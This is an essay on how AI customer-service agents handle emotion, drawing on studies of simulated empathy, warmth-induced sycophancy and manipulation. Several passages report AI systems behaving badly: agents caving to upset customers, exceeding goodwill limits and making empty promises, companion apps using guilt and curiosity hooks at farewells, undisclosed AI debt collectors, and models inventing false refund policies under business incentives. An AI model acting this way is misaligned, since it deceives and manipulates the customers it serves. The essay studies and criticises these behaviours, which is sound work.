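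*No Hard Feelings* found nearly the opposite. Its participants used a voice assistant that was either empathic or not, in an interaction that either failed or went smoothly. Empathy raised satisfaction and reduced verbal aggression, especially when the service failed. Perhaps a spoken apology sounds more natural than a typed one, or the empathic voice was simply more pleasant than a flat one. Averaging the two results would not resolve the disagreement. An operator with a voice agent has more reason to try empathy than one with a chat agent, and should check the effect on its own callers.

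Customers' reactions also depend on the task. In three experiments on service recovery (a company's attempts to put things right after a failure), *The Feeling Skills Gap* compared voice AI with human agents. Customers thought a company that used AI cared less about their needs, but only when the task called for emotional skill. On analytical tasks, the AI did about as well as the human agents. The paper attributes the gap to customers' sense that AI reduces a complicated experience to a few measurable parameters. It also cites earlier work on a "deception cost", the idea that the more human an AI is made to seem, the more its emotional shortcomings stand out.

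*Empathic chatbots* (Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée, 2025) reports three experiments in which a chatbot's empathy raised satisfaction by making customers feel more as though someone was there and by improving their view of the information they got. But when customers felt short of time, empathic chatbots could make the experience worse. For example, a person about to miss a flight would have to read through the sympathy to find the new gate.

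The effect of the problem's severity is harder to assess, because these experiments mostly compare a failure with no failure, and findings about a late parcel may not apply to a missing rent payment. Participants also generally imagined the loss. Someone who has actually lost money might want sympathy more, or have even less patience for it.

For the double-charged customer, though, most of the evidence suggests that a refund would help far more than sympathy. The company caused the problem and has ignored it twice. She is probably in a hurry and wants a transaction, and the task is to compare two entries in an account.

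### Does simulated empathy deceive?

Suppose a company found that "I share your frustration" did raise satisfaction. It might still be wrong to use it, on the ground that it deceives customers. The argument goes like this:

1. "I share your frustration" tells the customer that the speaker feels frustrated.
2. The agent doesn't feel frustrated, or the operator has no good reason to think it does.
3. The operator lets the agent say it anyway, because of how it affects customers.
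4. Some customers believe it, or respond as if they did.
5. It is wrong to create a false impression in people for your own benefit, unless you have a reason they would accept.

The weaker form of the second premise, which requires no theory of machine consciousness, is hard to deny. The third premise clearly holds when an operator has instructed the agent to "be empathetic." It is less certain when the agent's empathetic phrase comes from the model's general training and the operator never thought about it, though an operator that reads its transcripts will soon notice the phrase and can tell the agent to stop using it.

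Defenders of simulated empathy mostly dispute the first and fourth premises. They argue that human staff say "I'm so sorry to hear that" many times a day, and customers don't assume they feel sorrow each time. Some of those workers are surface acting, and others paste the line from a menu. Similarly, "Dear Sir" doesn't express affection. If customers understand such phrases as polite formulas, an AI that uses them asserts nothing false and deceives nobody.

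Some evidence supports this defence. The finding in *Bots with Feelings* depends on customers' belief that bots don't feel, so many customers evidently aren't fooled. *Why Consumers Prefer Chatbots' Simulated Empathy* (2026) reports four experiments in which 1,435 participants imagined good or bad events and told a chatbot or a person about them. Participants were more accepting of false empathy from the chatbot because they expected it to feel less than a person would. The paper also concludes that disclosing that software generated the emotion doesn't reduce engagement. The comparison is with a person who is faking empathy, whom people resent more because a person could have meant it, so the results don't show that people prefer a chatbot's sympathy to a friend's.

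Chai, Li and Huang, in *Machine talk*, found something similar about flattery in shops. Across five studies, consumers were more receptive to flattery from service robots than from human staff, because they thought the humans had selfish reasons for it and the robots had no motive. But even if a robot has no motive, the shop that programmed it does. Customers who relax around the robot overlook this, which makes the finding a worrying one to cite in defence of simulated empathy.

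The comparison with polite formulas fits some phrases better than others. One rough test is whether the customer could sensibly ask "Do you?" Nobody asks that about "Dear Sir" or "Sorry for the delay", but a customer might well ask it when a bot writes "I share your frustration", because that phrase still has its literal meaning. The operator would have no good answer. The phrase is also easy to replace, so an operator that keeps it presumably thinks it has an effect that "Sorry for the delay" doesn't.

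*No Hard Feelings* found that empathy worked by making people perceive more of a mind in the AI, which made it seem more socially present. People can perceive some mind in a voice assistant without believing that it suffers along with them, and they can enjoy a performance they know is a performance. But if the benefit depends on the impression that something is there to sympathise, the operator can't also claim that the AI's expression of sympathy is an empty courtesy.

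An empathetic tone can also lead customers to believe a chatbot is more competent than it is. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people an invented computer problem and a chatbot to help with it. The chatbot had two versions, both running on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. One adjusted its tone to the sentiment of each message, while the other stayed stoic and focused on the problem. About two-thirds of participants said the chatbot had solved their problem, with no significant difference between the versions, and negative feelings fell by about the same amount with either. Yet participants trusted the emotion-sensitive version more (4.14 out of 5, against 3.13) and were more confident that it had the knowledge to answer their questions (4.36 against 3.44).

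This was a class project with friends and relatives as participants, and a sample of 30 could easily miss a real difference in how many problems each version solved. Brun and colleagues nevertheless raise the right concern, which is that people may trust a system too much because it sounds emotionally aware. A customer can know perfectly well that software feels nothing and still take a kind tone as a sign that her refund is on its way. The reply about polite formulas doesn't touch this, because she isn't taking any sentence literally. She is drawing a conclusion about competence from a tone that costs nothing to produce. (Whether a warmer tone also makes a model less accurate is a separate problem.)

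The fifth premise allows an exception when there is a good reason. There might be one when someone is grieving or frightened and a kind word would help, and many people would accept that reason on reflection. Even then, the agent rarely has to make a claim about itself. When a widow asks the phone company to close her late husband's account, "I'm sorry for your loss" is so conventional that leaving it out would seem cruel, and an agent can say it as honestly as most clerks do. But it can't honestly say "I know how painful this is," because it doesn't know. It would do better to tell her which document it needs, confirm that the bills will stop, and ask whether she would rather talk to a person.

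## Sycophancy towards upset customers

Suppose instead that the customer who was charged twice is wrong about her bill. The phone company's records show that her bank declined February's payment, so the company collected it in March along with the usual one. She owed both payments, but nobody explained this to her on Monday or Wednesday, and she is just as upset.

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, or giving in to them, when that goes against the facts or the proper decision. An agent could agree with an upset customer that the company charged her twice when it didn't, or promise her a refund that the rules don't allow. It could also write "I've passed this to billing" and leave someone else to give her the bad news. This last example is the hardest to spot because the sentence may be true.

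### Giving in and using discretion

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) divides sycophancy into two failures. A model fails to be pressure-independent if, given the same question and evidence, pressure from the user changes how likely it is to give any of its possible replies. It fails to be evidence-responsive if its replies don't change when the evidence does. An agent that refuses every refund is pressure-independent but not evidence-responsive.

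In that paper the pressure is a claim to authority, but distress fits the definition equally well. Taken literally, pressure independence is too strict for customer service because it rules out even a gentler tone. It makes more sense to apply it only to the agent's decision. The customer's distress can change how the agent explains the February payment, but it should not change whether the agent calls it a mistake. If she sends a bank statement showing she had already paid for February, the agent should check again.

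Giving a customer something she isn't owed isn't always sycophantic, because many companies let staff make goodwill payments. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) wrote typical rules for their simulated agents. An agent could offer up to $200 in goodwill if the company was at fault or the problem had seriously affected the customer, but could promise a refund only if the record supported it. Under these rules, the phone company's agent could offer a credit for the two contacts that didn't solve the customer's problem, but couldn't call it a refund for a double charge. A good check for sycophancy is whether a calm customer with the same history would get the same credit.

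Some policies let customers get a different outcome by persisting. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests agents on 132 customer service cases, including 68 in which the agent may offer to pass a refused request to a manager and five in which the right action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing. In a pilot with one model, customers' behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy offered a route to a manager. This suggests that pushy customers didn't get the model to break rules without that option, which is mildly reassuring. But where the route exists, the agent should mention it to everyone it refuses, not only to those who push.

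Ambiguous rules are harder. *DRIP-R* (2026) covers retail cases where the policy is ambiguous and gives its agents personas that range from "direct" to "very helpful". An operator might choose a persona only to set the tone, but it could easily lead the agent to interpret an unclear returns policy more generously.

### The warmth experiment

The best evidence that a warm manner can make a model less truthful comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral Small and Qwen-32b.

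The warm models and the originals answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. (The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points can't be typical, since the average for every subject was below 9.)

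The researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger did not significantly change the gap, so the warm models still made more errors than the originals with angry users. When users stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. When they expressed both a wrong belief and an emotion, it was 12.1 points.

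This suggests that an AI agent handling complaints may be more likely to mislead a distressed customer than a furious one. The phone company's customer is most at risk if she is both frightened about the rent and wrong about the charge.

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of what the examples teach, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as the originals, and all but the smallest scored about the same as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. An operator that ran only those standard tests could miss the problem.

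Most operators write instructions for a model instead of retraining it. When the researchers asked for warmth in the instructions, the effects were smaller and less consistent, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama when users stated a wrong belief. Of the study's tests, this one is the most similar to a service agent told to be warm and talking to a mistaken customer.

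The resemblance is limited, though. All five models date from 2024, and they answered from memory, whereas a service agent can look up a payment. Access to the record should make the agent less likely to get the fact wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will state it plainly to a customer who doesn't want to hear it.

### Was it the warmth?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the *Nature* study misidentifies the cause. They fine-tuned three small models on a larger set of ChatGPT conversations, using one version with warm replies and another with the original replies. The models trained on the original replies also got worse, often by as much as the warm ones. Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They attribute much of the decline to training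 on casual conversations that look nothing like the test questions.

This doesn't explain why the cold models in the *Nature* study did not get worse. The results may differ because of the controls. Ibrahim and colleagues used freshly rewritten replies and tested coldness only on larger models, while Shi and colleagues used the old replies and models so small that almost any retraining could disturb them. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test could also show little effect of warmth, because the three models already gave the sycophantic answer about 94% to 96% of the time before training.

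Their tests of prompts are more relevant to operators. A warm prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones avoided this loss. The warm prompt raised Llama's score on mathematics but halved its score on medical reasoning, so an operator can't predict the effect on one model from the effect on another.

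Shi and colleagues also put factual questions in sad, angry, happy or desperate messages, and the models became slightly less sycophantic. But the original Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis support without answering the question. A service agent could fail in the same way by sympathising with a customer at length without telling her what the second payment was for.

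### Current models in longer conversations

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on 2026 models. It had eight models talk to a simulated user who kept pressing for a particular answer over five messages. It didn't retrain the models for warmth, so it isn't a replication of the *Nature* study. Its main advance is scoring sycophancy separately from coldness, which means failing to acknowledge or accurately represent what the user has shared. A model that says "I can see why that worried you" and keeps to the facts passes both tests.

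With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test this. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so the rates would be lower in everyday use. The models most often failed by abandoning a sound position because the user insisted. No model failed by ignoring good new evidence.

Instructions made a large difference. One prompt told the models to put accuracy first. Another kept most of the first prompt's rules about holding a position but also told the models to show warmth in proportion to what the user had shared.

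| Share of test conversations failed | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra: cold | 0.9% | 15.5% | under 2% |

The balanced prompt is more useful for customer service, but Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. They also didn't test agents that can issue refunds.

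In these conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models became more sycophantic with more turns and feedback, and that accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points when users pressed a false claim. An operator that tests only its agent's first answer to a complaint will therefore miss most of these failures. Operators also have a reason to stop long arguments. Once the agent has explained the February payment twice and the customer has offered nothing new, it should offer to transfer her to a person, because another round mostly gives the agent another chance to give in.

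### How approval teaches a model to agree

Models can learn sycophancy from users' approval. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If one signal is whether users liked the reply, and users like being agreed with, the model learns to agree.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy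 in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks mostly failed to catch the problem. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive results. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't be expected to detect sycophancy.

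Customer approval is a particularly poor measure of how well an agent handles complaints. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a simulated customer who demanded a full refund for a meal but refused to send a photo. The agent stayed polite, declined to pay on the spot and forwarded the request for a standard review. It scored 26 out of 28 for how it spoke and 12 out of 12 for its logic, but the customer's satisfaction was only 2 out of 5. Training the agent on satisfaction alone would teach it to pay, even when a customer is only pretending to be furious.

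Approval can also change an agent without retraining, if the agent stores past conversations and consults them later. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents memories that contained misleading entries, then had simulated users praise risky shortcuts and complain about careful answers. After three rounds of questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave bad answers 89% of the time with this feedback and 81% without it, so the planted memories account for most of the bad answers.

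### What agents promise to people who complain

Ng and colleagues ran the most direct test of complaint handling. They built 2,500 scenarios from real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery or ride services. A language model played the customer and revealed the story gradually, while the agent saw only a summary and the company's record. Another model scored how fairly the agent had treated the customer, from 1 to 5.

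Simulated customers accepted GPT-5's handling of their complaints in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the industry, compared with 52% to 66% for the older GPT-4o mini. But GPT-5's average fairness scores were only 3.4 to 3.7, and acceptance didn't always mean the complaint was resolved. Some customers had settled for a promised next step, such as an investigation, and the simulation ended before anyone had to carry it out.

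Agents often offered money before they understood the problem. Qwen3-32B made its first goodwill offer in its opening reply in 92% of the conversations examined, when customers had revealed about 19% of the relevant facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the best agents, had made an offer by its second reply in 79%. Ng and colleagues see this as a shortcut to closing the complaint. They also found that aggressive customers could push agents into being too accommodating, and that agents took too little initiative with passive customers.

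In one conversation, a customer had paid $399 for an airport lounge membership that didn't cover her trip. Qwen3-32B kept raising its offer, from $50 to $200 and then to $300, which was above its $200 limit, without ever working out what she was owed. When she asked for the full amount, it went back to $200, and she left to dispute the charge with her card company. It had also told her that a full refund was impossible, although the rules allowed one if the record showed that the company hadn't delivered what it promised.

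Promises about time can be just as empty. GPT-5 told a customer whose hotel booking had vanished that he would have the specific cause and the planned fixes within two business days. The rules let it promise a review, but it couldn't know when the review would find the cause. *Empty Commitments* (2026) treats promises that agents can't keep as a failure in their own right. Agents are most likely to make these promises to upset customers, because a firm date is calming.

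These are single conversations, so they don't show how often agents break limits or invent deadlines. The study also didn't compare the agents with human staff, who make hopeful promises too.

### Separating the decision from the wording

Two remedies worked in the same simulations. Giving agents a written procedure for handling complaints raised GPT-5's fairness score from 3.45 to 3.92 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 3.50 to 3.90, without increasing the goodwill they offered. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on good examples and on comparisons between better and worse replies raised its score from 2.95 to 3.58. Some of that improvement may reflect the scorer's biases, because the researchers chose the training examples partly by their fairness scores. The model's average goodwill offer also fell from $86 to $45, and more customers accepted its handling.

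A third approach is to decide what to do before writing a sympathetic reply. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) points out that by the time a company's assistant replies, it has already chosen whether to answer, act, refuse or involve a person, and that fluent wording makes a wrong choice worse. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a support assistant that separates the two steps. A large model chooses the action and whether to escalate, then a smaller one writes the reply using only information and decisions the system has approved.

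The paper's reason for the split is that errors are hard to trace when one model does everything, so the idea that it would also reduce sycophancy is an inference. The split also isn't enough by itself, because the customer's distress can still sway the deciding model if it reads the whole chat. An operator could instead give that model the payment records, the policy and a plain list of the customer's claims. The list should include facts the customer stated emotionally, such as having no money for rent, because a hardship policy may depend on them. The writing model's replies need checking too, since it could soften "no" into "we're looking into it".

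For the phone company's customer, the decision would be that the February payment stands, that the company should have explained it on Monday, and that she can have a later due date if the policy offers one. The agent could then write:

"I've checked both March payments. One was for March, and the other was for February, because your bank declined February's payment the first time. Both were due, so I can't refund the second one. We should have told you this on Monday, and I'm sorry we didn't. If paying both has left you short, I can delay your April bill by two weeks."

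The agent refuses early and plainly, and apologizes only for what the company did wrong. It would offer the later date to anyone in her position. If she replies that this is outrageous, the agent can agree that making two payments in one month is hard and offer to transfer her to a person, but its answer about the refund stays the same unless she has evidence that she had already paid for February.

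## Where responding to emotion becomes manipulation

A sycophantic agent gives in to an upset customer, but an agent can also fail by using a customer's feelings to make her give in to the company. If the phone company really did charge its customer twice, she could finish the chat calm and grateful but without a refund.

### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how they make it. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. Persuasion offers reasons the person can weigh, and coercion leaves them only one sensible option. People usually know when someone is persuading or coercing them. The paper treats deception as one kind of manipulation,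 but a manipulator can also influence desires and emotions without saying anything false.

This definition has trouble accounting for guilt trips and nagging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people commonly call these manipulation, although the target can hardly fail to notice them. Susser and colleagues reply that a guilt trip the target sees through is only attempted manipulation. That seems unconvincing, because people can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it.

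Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery or as pressure. Robert Noggle, who holds the trickery view, says that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, for example by causing a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King illustrate pressure with a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The trickery account leaves out nagging, while the pressure account leaves out misdirection. For customer service, a workable definition that draws on all these accounts is influence that works by exploiting a weakness or bypassing a person's judgement, as opposed to giving reasons.

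Susser and colleagues also require manipulation to be intentional, which is hard to apply to software. If a company trains a model on how many customers it keeps, the model could learn to make people feel guilty without anyone having chosen that tactic. Michael Klenk's account works better here. He argues that manipulators disregard whether their method shows people any reason to do what the manipulator wants. A company that rewards its agent for retention and never reads the transcripts fits that description.

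Comforting someone isn't manipulation if the comfort matches the facts. An agent that tells a customer "The refund has gone through, and you'll have it before your rent is due" gives her a good reason to be calm, while one that says "Don't worry, these things sort themselves out" calms her without giving her a good reason.

It is harder to say whether good manners count as manipulation. Shlomo Cohen counts it as manipulation to quell someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes smoothly. But he thinks such manipulation is so useful that manipulation isn't typically bad. The more common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the presumption against it, such as the need to make a terrorist reveal where a bomb is. An operator doesn't need to settle how broadly to define manipulation. "Thank you for waiting" doesn't change the customer's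 decision, so it is harmless on either view.

### Three tests

Anne Barnhill argues that applied ethicists often don't need an agreed definition of manipulation. They can identify the feature of an influence that made people object and ask whether it is a problem. For a service agent, they can do this by asking three questions.

One test for manipulation is whether the tactic benefits the customer, by her own standards, as well as the company. The company's profit alone doesn't show manipulation, because every sale is meant to bring in profit. Benefit to the customer isn't a sufficient test either, since a company could manipulate people for their own good.

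One test for manipulation is to ask what would happen if the agent disclosed its tactic, for example by adding, "I'm mentioning this now because you sound relieved, and relieved customers buy more." If the tactic would then stop working, or if the customer would object to it, it depended on her not knowing. The reasoning comes from Susser and colleagues, who point out that people can allow for an influence once they know about it. The test won't catch everything, because a guilt trip can work even when the customer recognizes it.

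One test of manipulation is whether the tactic exploits a weakness that the system has detected. Susser and colleagues distinguish biases that most people share from vulnerabilities particular to one person, such as a fear or a shortage of money. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. Susser and colleagues also imagine a bank that advertises high-interest loans to people it knows are desperate. An agent that infers distress gives an ordinary company similar knowledge, which the company can use during the same chat.

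Inaccuracy is no defence here. A company that targets frightened customers is aiming at fear, even if most of its detector's alerts are wrong.

### Soothing, discounts, upsells and guilt

Suppose the agent tells the customer who really did pay twice, "I'm so sorry this has been stressful. Your account is in good standing, and there's nothing you need to do." Everything after the apology could be true, but she feels better, thanks the agent and leaves without her money. This serves only the company, and it works because she is worn out after three attempts. It would fail if the agent added, "We do owe you a refund, but I'm hoping you'll let it go." Calming her is fine once the agent has told her that the company owes her a refund and when she will get it. An operator can check its records for this failure by counting the satisfied customers who left with a valid claim unpaid.

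Offering a retention discount to a frustrated customer isn't manipulative. Suppose a customer writes, "I'm getting fed up with this," and the agent offers six months at $10 off, which it doesn't offer to customers who sound content. The lower price is a genuine reason to stay, and it's still worth having when the customer knows why they got it. The discount is, however, unfair to customers who were just as annoyed but stayed polite.

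Responding to emotion becomes manipulation when the system uses its reading of a customer's emotions to find a vulnerability. For example, an agent might detect that a customer is worried about money, then offer a lower monthly bill and play down the two-year contract that comes with it. A company that wants to keep its retention discounts could offer them to everyone who asks to cancel, without inferring anyone's emotions.

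An upsell timed to a customer's relief is harder to judge. The agent confirms a refund, the customer writes "oh thank god", and the agent offers her a service for $8 a month. Timing alone doesn't make this manipulative, because a waiter who offers dessert after dinner is also timing a sale. If the service is alerts about unusual charges, she can see why the agent brought it up. But if it is unrelated insurance, the only reason to offer it at that moment is that relief may have made her less cautious. An operator could test how much mood matters by emailing a random half of these offers the next day instead. A large drop in sales among the delayed offers would suggest that mood had influenced purchases, though some customers won't open the email.

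An agent can also appeal to guilt, for example by answering a cancellation with "After six years together, it really hurts to see you go." A customer who ends a contract on its own terms has let nobody down, so on Noggle's account the agent is trying to make her feel an emotion that doesn't fit. It is also claiming a feeling it has no grounds to claim. The message benefits only the company and probably works best on people who find it hard to say no. Telling her "You'll lose your phone number if you cancel today" is different, provided it's true, because she would want to know.

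### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, already use lines much like that one. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to these farewells used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, never used it, so companion apps can evidently operate without it.

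To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The plain goodbye reply differed slightly between the two experiments.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Extra seconds in the chat | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
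|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure is a 14-fold increase in engagement, but the baseline was close to zero. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 seconds and three messages longer than a plain goodbye. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger led people to send more messages in all five manipulative conditions. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Neither did guilt, perhaps because 15 minutes is too little time to form a friendship. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers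 read, the user said again that they wanted to leave.

Much of this won't transfer to a phone company. People use companion apps for companionship, but they contact customer support to get something done, such as getting a refund. Nobody in these experiments had a contract or any money at stake, and lingering for 80 seconds as a paid participant is very different from abandoning a cancellation as a customer.

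Operators should worry most about the curiosity hook. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't seem to need a relationship. People rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye but were no keener to quit the app. An agent that says "Before you cancel, there's something on your account you should see" could therefore delay customers without prompting the complaints that would alert the company to the problem. The guilt trip, by contrast, looks bad for business as well as wrong. The line "I exist solely for you" held people for less time than any other tactic and sharply raised their intention to quit.

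### Debt collectors that show displeasure on instruction

Pressure may work better on strangers than guilt does. Fang and colleagues ran two randomised field experiments with a loan collection firm, comparing its human workers with AI agents that didn't disclose they were AI. The AI agents were told which emotions to display, and displayed them more accurately than the human workers did. They outperformed the humans by 49% to 94% when the emotion suited the borrower, meaning positive emotions for those with a minor delay and negative emotions for those who were repeatedly late. When the emotion was unsuitable, they did worse than the humans, which the researchers attributed to the AI following its instructions unwaveringly.

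This evidence is about displaying emotion and has little bearing on reading it. The repayment record determined which emotion was suitable, and the paper's summary of the experiments mentions no attempt to infer how a borrower felt, so a company can't cite the 94% as a reason to buy an emotion classifier.

It also shouldn't count on the 94% for debt collection in general. Marginal Revolution's *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (2025) quotes a paper by Choi, Huang, Yang and Zhang in which AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Bringing in human callers six days after a missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers called first by AI had still repaid 1% less of the late payment than those called only by humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments. The researchers suspect that AI is worse at extracting promises that feel binding. The two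 studies' results may differ because of the emotional instructions, the technology or whether borrowers realised they were talking to software.

Fang and colleagues advise managers to use "negative-emotion AI strategically" to increase compliance and spare employees burnout. Sparing employees is a real benefit, but the result that supports the advice is about payments, and it doesn't show whether borrowers paid with money they could spare or money they needed for rent. Someone with repeated delays may be putting off a bill they could easily pay, or may have no money to pay it. Displeasure from an AI agent might get a procrastinator to pay, but it can only frighten a person who is broke or push them into another loan.

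A lender is entitled to its money and can say so firmly. "If you miss this payment, we'll report it to the credit agency" gives the borrower a reason to pay, if it's true. A displeased tone also suggests that a person on the line is losing patience and might act on it. No person was on the line, and the callers concealed that. The experiments can't show whether the tone would still work on a borrower who knew, so the tactic hasn't passed the disclosure test.

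The failure with unsuitable emotions is also a warning, because software that follows its instructions will stay stern with a crying borrower, when a human collector could soften whatever the manual says. This is one case where emotion inference could protect people, if the operator used signs of distress only to stop the pressure and offer a payment plan or a transfer to a person.

### What agents do when lying would save the company money

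An AI agent may manipulate customers even if its operator never asked it to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models in eight areas of customer service, including airline refunds, subscription cancellations and debt collection. The researchers based the cases on actual laws and company policies. In a typical case, the store owes a customer a refund to her card but would rather keep the money.

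Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to, and they scored only the conversations in which it had answered correctly. This made it much less likely that a false statement to the customer was an honest mistake. The model then received a private business objective that favoured the company, with no instruction to lie, and talked to a simulated customer. In the refund example, the agent invents a policy about opened packages.

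Under the incentive alone, the models lied in about a quarter of the conversations on average. When their instructions told them to deny the entitlement and make up an explanation, they lied in about 69%. The averages hide enormous differences between models. (The ranges below cover customers who started with low, medium and high trust in the agent.)

| Share of conversations with a lie | Incentive only | Told to lie |
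|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 9–14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36–38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36–39% | 84–88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

Outside debt collection, between 82% and 96% of the lies involved a false policy. Lies about subscriptions usually came with coercion as well.

Customers' trust hardly affected how often the models lied, but it strongly affected how often the lies succeeded. Among the 11 models that lied most readily, about 18% of the lies told under the incentive alone succeeded with distrustful customers, compared with 58% with trusting ones. Some of that 40-point difference is built into the simulation, because the researchers programmed the trusting customers to check fewer claims. Brun and colleagues' small experiment found that people trusted a chatbot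 more when it adapted its tone to their mood. Together, these results suggest that a warm manner could make a dishonest agent more effective, but nobody has tested that combination.

The study didn't involve reading emotions, and real customers may be better or worse than simulated ones at spotting an invented policy. Its clearest lesson is that a seemingly harmless instruction like "Keep refund costs down" is enough to make some models lie to customers who are in the right. Training a model on honest examples reduced lying under this incentive, while training that favoured the company didn't significantly increase it.

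### What developers let operators instruct

The companies that train the models publish documents about how the models should behave, including the limits on an operator's instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of its document in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (the operators, in customer service) direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

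Two of the five values apply directly to manipulation. Honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and does, and facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An agent that soothes a customer into dropping a valid claim violates both. The upsell is harder to judge by these values, and the Model Spec may not help much with such cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it solid but complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

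OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* also sets out an aim to optimise for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that does users no good. That aim is OpenAI's own. A phone company that builds an agent on OpenAI's model has its own goals, so the boundaries have to protect the agent's users from manipulation.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets out the character and conduct the company wants from them. It lets operators, the businesses that deploy Claude, restrict what the model helps with, and Claude needn't explain why. But Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can seek help elsewhere. A phone company can therefore stop Claude from processing cancellations, but Claude should tell a customer who wants to cancel that it can't do it, and not keep her talking.

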